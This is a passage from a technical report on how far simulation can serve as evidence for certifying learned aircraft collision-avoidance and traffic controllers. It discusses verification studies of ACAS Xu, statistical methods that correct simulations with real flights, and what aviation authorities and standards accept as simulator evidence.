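The proof also failed with a pilot delay of 3 seconds, because the network could keep reversing its advice before the pilot had acted on it. Julian and Kochenderfer restored safety by adding a rule against repeated reversals, so the proof with delay covers the modified system.

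They also write in their introduction that they could prove safety with sensor error, but their results do not support this. They could not verify HorizontalCAS when they allowed position errors of 5% of the distance to the intruder. They suggest that discouraging reversals would fix this too, but report no proof of it.

HorizontalCAS had little tolerance for other changes. The original proof assumed the intruder flew straight. After it was retrained with more frequent alerts, the system tolerated turn rates that differed from the assumed values by up to 0.2 degrees per second. An ordinary aircraft turn is about 3 degrees per second.

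### Why another study found collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the original 45 networks over their full range of speeds. They worked backwards from collisions to find starting situations that could lead to them. To make this manageable, they rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, then replayed any collision they found without the rounding.

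They usually found a collision within a minute, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. In one case, a faster intruder approached from behind, and the system turned the slower aircraft back into danger when it was already moving out of the intruder's path. The risk ratio would count this as an induced NMAC, but the average could still be good.

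Random simulation rarely found some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, with starting situations spread evenly over the operating range. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 NMACs. When their vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07 per batch, so about 93% of batches would contain none. For those batches, the 3/*n* rule would correctly give an upper limit of two NMACs per million encounters, but would not show whether a collision was possible.

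The two studies' findings are compatible because they apply to different speeds. Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the speeds in HorizontalCAS at about 118 knots for the protected aircraft and 110 for the intruder. At those speeds, Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded version of the original system was safe. The collisions occurred at other speeds, often with a slow aircraft and a fast intruder.

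| Study and system | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, VerticalCAS | Proved safe | Level intruder, limited accelerations, perfect sensors; extra rule needed for a 3-second delay |
| Julian and Kochenderfer, HorizontalCAS | Proved safe | Straight-flying intruder, one fixed speed for each aircraft, no delay, perfect sensors |
| Bak and Tran, ACAS Xu prototype | Collisions found | Straight-flying intruder, full speed range, no delay, perfect sensors |
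| Bak and Tran, rounded prototype | Proved safe | As above, but protected aircraft flies at 592 to 711 knots |
| Clavière and colleagues, ACAS Xu networks | 90.3% of starting situations proved safe | Straight-flying intruder at the same altitude, fixed speeds of 415 and 355 knots, perfect sensors |

Bak and Tran also checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot width of the NMAC zone in 0.42 seconds, so the checks could miss a brief NMAC. Clavière and colleagues covered every moment, but their analysis took 12 days for one pair of speeds and could not determine whether 9.7% of starting situations were safe. The proved share was lowest, around 75%, when the intruder approached from the front left or front right. Clavière and colleagues suggest switching to a more robust controller in situations without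 a proof.

Unlike simulation, a proof can cover a range of accelerations, delays and sensor errors without estimating how likely each one is. If the real values always stay within those ranges, the proof applies to real flight with no loss from the *T*ε bound. Existing proofs cover ranges that are too narrow for ordinary traffic, in which intruders turn, sensors have errors and pilots respond at different times.

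### Correcting many simulated flights with a few real ones

Real flights can measure a simulator's error directly. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that corrects many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. One version of the estimator is

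$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the average result of *N* simulated flights. The second is the average difference between the real results of *n* flights, *Y<sub>i</sub>*, and the simulated results of the same flights, *f<sub>i</sub>*. If the simulator is too optimistic by the same amount everywhere, the second term removes the error.

For example, a drone leaves its permitted corridor in 10% of 1,000 simulated flights. The developer makes 50 real flights and repeats each in the simulator with the measured wind. The drone leaves the corridor on 12 of the real flights. The simulator predicts 6 of those 12 and gives no false alarms. The estimate is

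$$0.10+\frac{12-6}{50}=0.22$$

The real flights alone would give an estimate of 24%, with a standard error of 6.0 percentage points. Combining them with the simulations reduces the standard error to 4.7 points. Real flights alone would need to number about 83 to match that, so the simulations add as much precision as about 33 more real flights.

The real flights have to be a random sample of the conditions that matter. If the team flies only on calm days, the correction measures the simulator's error only in calm air.

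Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a closely related method called *control variates*. They multiply the simulated results by a factor chosen to reduce the uncertainty as much as possible. With *n* paired flights, *k* further simulations and a correlation ρ between paired results, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac1n\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\operatorname{Var}(Y)$$

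With unlimited simulations, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the number of real flights needed by 81%, but a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by only 25%. Luo and colleagues also train a model to predict real results from simulated ones, which can raise the correlation. Training this model usually uses some of the paired flights, which a project with only 50 may not be able to spare.

Badithela and colleagues tested their method on robot arms, with 60 paired trials at a time. For one policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method saved more than 25% of the real trials. The formula above would give a saving of nearly half with 700 extra simulations. The actual saving was smaller partly because the method's confidence intervals have to remain valid with small samples. For another policy, tested from three starting positions, the correlation was about −0.05, and simulation did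 not help.

They also warn that the intervals from control variates may be too narrow, because the method estimates its own uncertainty from the few paired trials. In their tests, adding simulations could make these intervals less likely to contain the true value. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to delicate robot tasks and uses 3D reconstructions of real scenes to create the matching simulations.

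### Why flights without failures correct so little

Now suppose the developer wants to estimate the NMAC rate. There are no NMACs in 50 real flights, none in the 50 matching simulations and one in a million further simulations. The correction is zero, so the combined estimate is one in a million.

That estimate is much less certain than it looks. The correction has to account for failures that happen in reality but not in the simulator, which can be observed only in the real flights. By the 3/*n* rule, seeing none in 50 real flights means they could still occur in up to about 6% of flights. The upper limit for the combined estimate is therefore also about 6%, the same as without any simulations, and running another billion simulations would not lower it.

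A standard calculation would not reveal the problem. All 50 differences are zero, so their sample variance is zero and the correction appears exact. The correlation is undefined because neither set of results varies. Luo and colleagues state that estimating rare extremes is outside the focus of their method.

Flight tests of collision avoidance are even less suited to estimating NMAC rates, because test teams keep the aircraft safely apart. According to Katz and colleagues, the developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to update and validate their simulation tools and to find performance problems. Scripted encounters are not a random sample of ordinary traffic, so even 279 without an NMAC would not show that fewer than 1% of ordinary encounters end in one.

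The developer can learn more from each flight by measuring a quantity that varies from flight to flight, such as the closest distance to another aircraft. Suppose this distance averages 400 metres in the simulator, with a standard deviation of 50 metres, but 380 metres in 50 real flights, with a standard deviation of 60 metres. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the probability of passing within 150 metres is about 3 in 10 million in the simulator and 6 in 100,000 in reality. The developer has therefore found a large error in the simulator even though none of the real flights had an NMAC.

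But a standard deviation estimated from 50 flights is accurate only to within about 10%. The real probability is about 1 in 100,000 if the true value is 54 metres, and about 25 in 100,000 if it is 66 metres. The calculation also assumes that the normal distribution holds far beyond the distances flown. A rare fault that sends the aircraft the wrong way would break that assumption, and 50 ordinary flights would probably not include one.

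## What do aviation authorities accept as evidence from simulation?

Aviation authorities rely on simulation for training pilots, approving collision avoidance systems and, to a lesser extent, certifying aircraft. Simulator requirements differ among these uses, and none were written for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Official guidance on AI is meant to fill that gap but is unfinished.

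### Comparing a training simulator with flight data

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) once accepted simulator training only as a supplement to training in the aircraft. According to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), a 1980 rule let airlines use advanced simulators for up to 100% of some training and testing. The permitted share depends on the simulator's qualification level, which runs from A to D.

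The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same four levels for full flight simulators. The operator compiles a qualification test guide, which compares the simulator's results with data from the real aircraft. EASA's *Certification Specifications for Aeroplane Flight Simulation Training Devices* (2018) set a tolerance for each test, including these:

| Test | Airspeed | Other tolerances |
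|---|---|---|
| Normal take-off | ±3 knots | Pitch ±1.5°, height ±6 m |
| Normal climb | ±3 knots | Rate of climb ±5% or ±100 ft/min |
| Descent at idle power | ±3 knots | Rate of descent ±5% or ±200 ft/min |

If a test has two tolerances for one quantity, the operator may normally use the looser one. Level A simulators, the simplest full simulators, often need to show only the "correct trend and magnitude" when they first qualify.

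These tolerances are tight for training but can be loose for air traffic control. Suppose a simulated airliner descends at 2,200 feet per minute when the real one descends at 2,000. The descent test has to cover at least 1,000 feet, which takes about 30 seconds. The simulated aircraft ends the test about 100 feet too low, and the simulator still passes. If the same error lasts five minutes, the aircraft is 1,000 feet too low, which equals the vertical separation minimum.

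Even so, most simulators used in research on learned controllers could not meet this standard. Project Bluebird's digital twin had an average error of 566 feet per minute in its descent rates, though its task was harder because it had to predict ordinary flights without data on each aircraft's weight.

Europe is replacing its fixed simulator levels with a "capability signature" for each simulator, described in EASA's *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)*. The signature lists the simulator's features and the fidelity of each, so a training organisation can choose a device that suits a particular task. EASA's *CS-FSTD* (2026), which came out on 15 July, will replace the older specifications on 30 April 2028.

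### What the latency limits measure

Both authorities also limit how long a simulator may take to respond to the pilot. The US limits below come from the FAA's *14 CFR Part 60*. The last two rows come from EASA's *Draft Certification Specifications for Flight Simulation Training Devices (CS-FSTD)* (2025), and the final 2026 text may differ.

| Rules | Motion | Instruments | View outside |
|---|---|---|---|
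| US, levels C and D | 100 ms | 100 ms | 120 ms |
| US, levels A and B | 300 ms | 300 ms | 300 ms |
| Europe until 2028, levels C and D | 150 ms | 150 ms | 150 ms |
| Europe until 2028, levels A and B | 300 ms | 300 ms | 300 ms |
| European draft, middle fidelity | 100 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| European draft, highest fidelity | 100 ms | 100 ms | 120 ms |

For levels C and D, the US limits count delay from the moment the real aircraft would respond, so they restrict the delay that the simulator's computers, displays and motion system add. A shorter delay is always better in this test. According to the draft European text, the European test is not intended as a comparison with the aircraft.

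A simulator for a learned controller has to reproduce the real system's delay. A simulator with no transport delay would have hidden the oscillation that some networks produced in Wada and colleagues' wind-tunnel aeroplane.

Current European rules also allow a different test, in which the simulator must respond no earlier than the real aircraft and no more than 150 milliseconds after it. This test would catch a simulator that responds too quickly to a pilot, but would still not cover the path that a software command takes from an onboard computer to the control surfaces.

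The limits hardly matter for a controller that separates airliners. If a spoken instruction takes effect after 16 seconds, 100 milliseconds is less than 1% of that delay.

### Why a good training simulator can mislead a software test

The European Union's regulation defines these simulators as devices for training, testing and checking pilots, so many of the tests concern what a pilot feels, hears and sees. For example, the US rules for level D require engine noise to match the real aircraft's to within 5 decibels in each frequency band, and both sets of rules include a test of the contrast of the view outside. A policy that receives numbers from a data link instead needs realistic sensor errors, missing messages and update rates, and the tests of motion, sound and vision do not measure these.

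EASA allows simplified models of wind shear, a sudden change of wind over a short distance, so that encounters can be repeated. Repetition helps an instructor compare trainees, but a learned controller may memorise the sequence and fail if the wind changes a second later than it did in training.

Pilots also bring knowledge that a policy lacks. An airline pilot has usually flown other aircraft, and flies with a supervising captain after simulator training. If the simulated rudder feels slightly wrong, the pilot can adjust. A policy trained only in the simulator has no other experience and may have come to depend on the error.

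A qualified simulator can still be useful for testing software. Its flight model has passed many comparisons with real flights, so it is probably a better starting point than an unvalidated model. The developer would need to add the sensors, delays and traffic that affect the controller, then validate those parts separately.

### Scoring a simulator without weather or latency

NASA has a standard that applies more directly to engineering decisions. The current version is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), known as NASA-STD-7009B, and a handbook that NASA (2026) published in February suggests ways to comply with it. An older version of NASA's software rules requires projects to use validated and accredited simulations when they qualify flight software. (Accreditation is official acceptance of a simulation for a particular purpose.)

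The standard includes an assessment of credibility, which a post on the modelling site SimTK defines as "the quality to elicit belief or trust" in the results. The post lists eight factors that contribute to credibility. In the original 2008 standard, assessors scored each factor from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. NASA revised the assessment in 2016, so a formal review today should use the current wording.

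Suppose a developer uses a simulator with no wind, storms or latency to choose the safer of two learned controllers for en route traffic. The scores below are illustrative.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 3 | The developer has tested the code and measured its numerical errors |
| Validation | 2 | Single aircraft match recorded flights in calm air, but nobody has checked whole traffic scenes |
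| Input pedigree | 2 | The flight plans come from documented records |
| Results uncertainty | 1 | The developer describes the effect of missing wind only in words |
| Results robustness | 0 | The simulator cannot vary wind or delay, so their effect on the ranking is unknown |
| Use history | 1 | The simulator has passed only simple tests |
| Management | 2 | The team follows an established process for changes |
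| People's qualifications | 3 | The team has long experience of simulation |

Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation tests whether those equations describe reality well enough. A simulator can therefore do well in verification even if it assumes that every command takes effect instantly.

The average score is 1.75. If the developer raised both the experience and management scores to 4 by hiring more experienced people and improving the management, the average would rise to about 2.1 without any change to the simulator. The zero for robustness is more informative than the average because it shows which evidence is missing. The developer could raise that score by adding an adjustable delay and rerunning the comparison, even before measuring the real delay.

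The same scores could be acceptable for a less risky decision, such as choosing which of ten early designs to develop further. According to NASA slides (2010), the risk posed by a simulation's intended use should determine whether it falls within the scope of the standard. At that time, each programme decided whether to apply the standard.

### Limits on the risk ratio

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, sets outcome limits for collision avoidance systems such as TCAS. Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, limits their risk ratio, measured in collisions.

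| Other aircraft | Highest permitted risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Has no collision avoidance system | 0.18 |
| Has a system, but its pilot does not respond | 0.32 |
| Has a system, and its pilot responds | 0.04 |

The middle limit is probably the loosest because the two systems coordinate. If one advises a climb, the other advises a descent, so a pilot who ignores the advice undermines their joint plan.

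Developers calculate these ratios in simulation because no airline could compare the same encounters in service with and without the system. ICAO therefore specifies many of the simulated conditions, including a standard encounter model, altimeter errors and a pilot who starts to respond five seconds after the first advisory. Developers who follow these rules can compare their results.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's ratios for TCAS were well within the limits, at 0.016 when both pilots responded and 0.096 when one did not. The comparison is only rough because the laboratory used its own encounter models.

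Unmanned aircraft need a "detect and avoid" system to replace a pilot looking out of the window. The standards organisation ASTM set risk-ratio limits for smaller unmanned aircraft in the 2020 edition of F3442. The limit for near mid-air collisions (NMACs) is 0.18 if the other aircraft broadcasts its position and 0.30 if it does not. The standard also limits how often aircraft come within 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. Developers can observe many more of these events than NMACs because the distances are larger.

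ASTM does not prescribe a particular sensor or algorithm, so the applicant has to model the sensor realistically. Let *q* be the probability that the sensor detects an intruder in time, and let *r* be the risk ratio when it does. If an undetected intruder is as dangerous as it would be without the system, the overall risk ratio is

$$qr+(1-q)$$

Suppose controller A has *r* = 0.02 and controller B has *r* = 0.05.

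| Share of intruders detected in time | Risk ratio, A | Risk ratio, B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.31 | 0.34 |

With perfect detection, A appears to leave less than half the risk that B does. With 70% detection, their risks are nearly equal and both exceed the 0.30 limit. A needs a detection rate of about 71% to meet the limit and B needs about 74%, so whether either system passes depends mostly on the sensor. An applicant who validated the controller carefully but guessed the detection rate would have little evidence that the system meets the limit.

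The US standards body RTCA has a separate standard, DO-365, for larger unmanned aircraft. It covers systems in which a remote pilot receives the alert and decides how to manoeuvre, so the simulation has to include the radio link and the pilot's decision time as well as the aircraft's response.

### How far beyond the test points can a simulation go?

Manufacturers also want to use simulation to show that an aircraft meets certification requirements, especially where a flight test would be dangerous. In Europe, the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation project (RoCS) developed guidance for doing this with helicopters. Engine failure during take-off is a good candidate for simulation, because testing every combination of weight, altitude and wind in flight would put the crew at great risk.

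The RoCS guidance distinguishes the domain of validation, where the team has compared the simulation with test data, from the domain of prediction, where it wants to use the results. The guidance also considers how much the certification decision would rely on the simulation. A manufacturer might use the simulation only to prepare for a flight test or to find the most critical test point. Using it to replace the flight test requires much stronger evidence.

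Predictions between validated points are generally safer than predictions beyond them. For example, suppose a helicopter loses 10, 13 and 18 metres of height after an engine failure at weights of 2,000, 2,400 and 2,800 kilograms. Straight lines between neighbouring points and a smooth curve through all three both fit these points exactly. The table shows the height loss each predicts at two other weights.

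| Weight | Straight lines | Curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 kg | 15.5 m | 15.25 m | 0.25 m |
| 3,600 kg | 28 m | 34 m | 6 m |

Both models have zero error at the tested weights, so those tests cannot show which model to trust at 3,600 kilograms. A physical explanation for the curve would help, as would another test closer to that weight. Extrapolating further therefore requires more justification, and a flight test may be the only convincing evidence if a new effect could appear, such as part of the rotor stalling.

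EASA's training rules similarly require certain simulators to show the instructor when the aircraft leaves the range of airflow angles for which the aerodynamic model has support. The display must also reflect whether that support comes from flight tests or prediction. The requirement exists because a trainee recovering from a stall can easily fly beyond the data.

The same display would be useful for a learned controller. A developer could record every simulated second the policy spends outside the validated range and check whether its advantage depends on those seconds. If policy A beats policy B only by flying at angles that nobody has tested, the ranking is an extrapolation, even if both policies start from ordinary conditions.

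### AI guidance has not reached reinforcement learning

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning gives guidance for Level 1 AI, which assists a person, and Level 2 AI, which works with a person as a team. The paper's main method is "learning assurance", in which the developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate and shows that the training and test data represent them.

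This works most naturally when the data exist before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the policy's own actions determine which situations it encounters, so the data change as it learns. The simulator and the reward generate the data, and an authority would need evidence about both.

EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised learning, in which software learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in examples without them. Reinforcement learning is to follow. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

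The US has started differently, with the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which sets out how the agency intends to develop its approach but does not create a certification rule. The roadmap distinguishes learned systems, whose behaviour is fixed before release, from systems that keep learning in service. Unmanned Airspace reports that the roadmap treats the need to assure each new version as a limit on how often a developer can update a learned system. In-service data can reveal faults and show how urgent an update is.

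Most of the policies described in earlier sections would count as learned systems if their developers stopped training them before release. Retraining one in an improved simulator would create a new version. The developer could not assume that the old evidence still applied, because correcting the simulated wind, for instance, might also change how the policy handles traffic in still air.

Two industry standards bodies, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, are jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324, the technical standard that could connect such principles to certification. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. A presentation the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

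| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Treatment of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 2 | Published guidance | Left for later |
| EASA's first AI proposal | Proposed in 2025 | Left for later |
| FAA's AI roadmap | Published plan | No certification method |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Separate analysis of gaps due on 30 June 2027 |

The separate gap analysis suggests that the standards committee does not expect the main document to be enough for reinforcement learning. Publishing the gap analysis would be a step towards a method, but someone would still have to supply what it identifies as missing.

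*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US Department of Transportation's repository, also describes uncertainty about how to certify AI for flight control and collision avoidance. The work was done from 2021 to 2024, so the report may not reflect the latest methods.

One possible workaround is to use reinforcement learning to find a policy, then train a second network to imitate its decisions. The second step is supervised learning, which the current guidance covers. Following that guidance could show that the second network copied the policy correctly, but the network would also copy any mistakes the policy learned from the simulator.

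For now, an applicant with a policy trained by reinforcement learning must itself propose much of the evidence. It has to explain which omissions in the simulator matter, how to measure them, how large an error is acceptable, and how flight tests will check these answers, for example through stages like those used on the X-62A VISTA. An authority may reject the proposal, so agreeing on it early could save years of work.

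### Should the threshold be fixed or depend on the use?

A fixed threshold is easy to enforce. An inspector can repeat the same test every year and see whether a software change has made the simulator worse. Applicants know the requirement in advance, and an authority can treat them equally. A fixed threshold also stops a developer from choosing the limit after measuring the error, such as setting it at 200 feet per minute after measuring 180.

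The accuracy required depends on the decision. Suppose a controller lets two climbing aircraft cross with 200 feet more vertical separation than the minimum. It can tolerate a steady climb-rate error of 100 feet per minute if it predicts two minutes ahead, but only 40 if it predicts five minutes ahead. The European tolerance of 100 feet per minute for a normal climb would be just tight enough for the first case and too loose for the second.

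Authorities already adjust their requirements when a simulator's use changes. In 2016, the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope* added standards for simulating full stalls, icing and landings in gusts so that pilots could train for them. A simulator that was good enough for ordinary flying might not have simulated a stall well enough. Europe's new capability signatures take the idea further by matching each device to the training task.

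Learned controllers are another reason not to rely only on a fixed test. If the test uses a published encounter model, a developer can train a controller on millions of encounters from that model. The controller may then pass because it has adapted to the model's mix of speeds and turns. An authority could reduce this risk by keeping some encounters secret or by drawing them from newer traffic, although either would make results harder to compare.

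Thresholds based on intended use have weaknesses too. They require more expertise from the authority and give every applicant an incentive to argue for a loose one. Even a careful team may struggle to choose the right threshold. Keane and colleagues, for example, have not yet set a pass mark for the spread of Project Bluebird's simulated descents.

The most promising arrangement is to derive the simulator's tolerances from a fixed acceptable risk. An authority could set a maximum risk ratio and a required confidence level. The applicant would then calculate how much error in delay, wind or position the result could tolerate, and commit to those limits before running the final tests. Collision avoidance rules already fix the risk ratio, but they also prescribe much of the simulation. That suits a hand-written system better than a learned one, which can overfit to the prescribed simulation.
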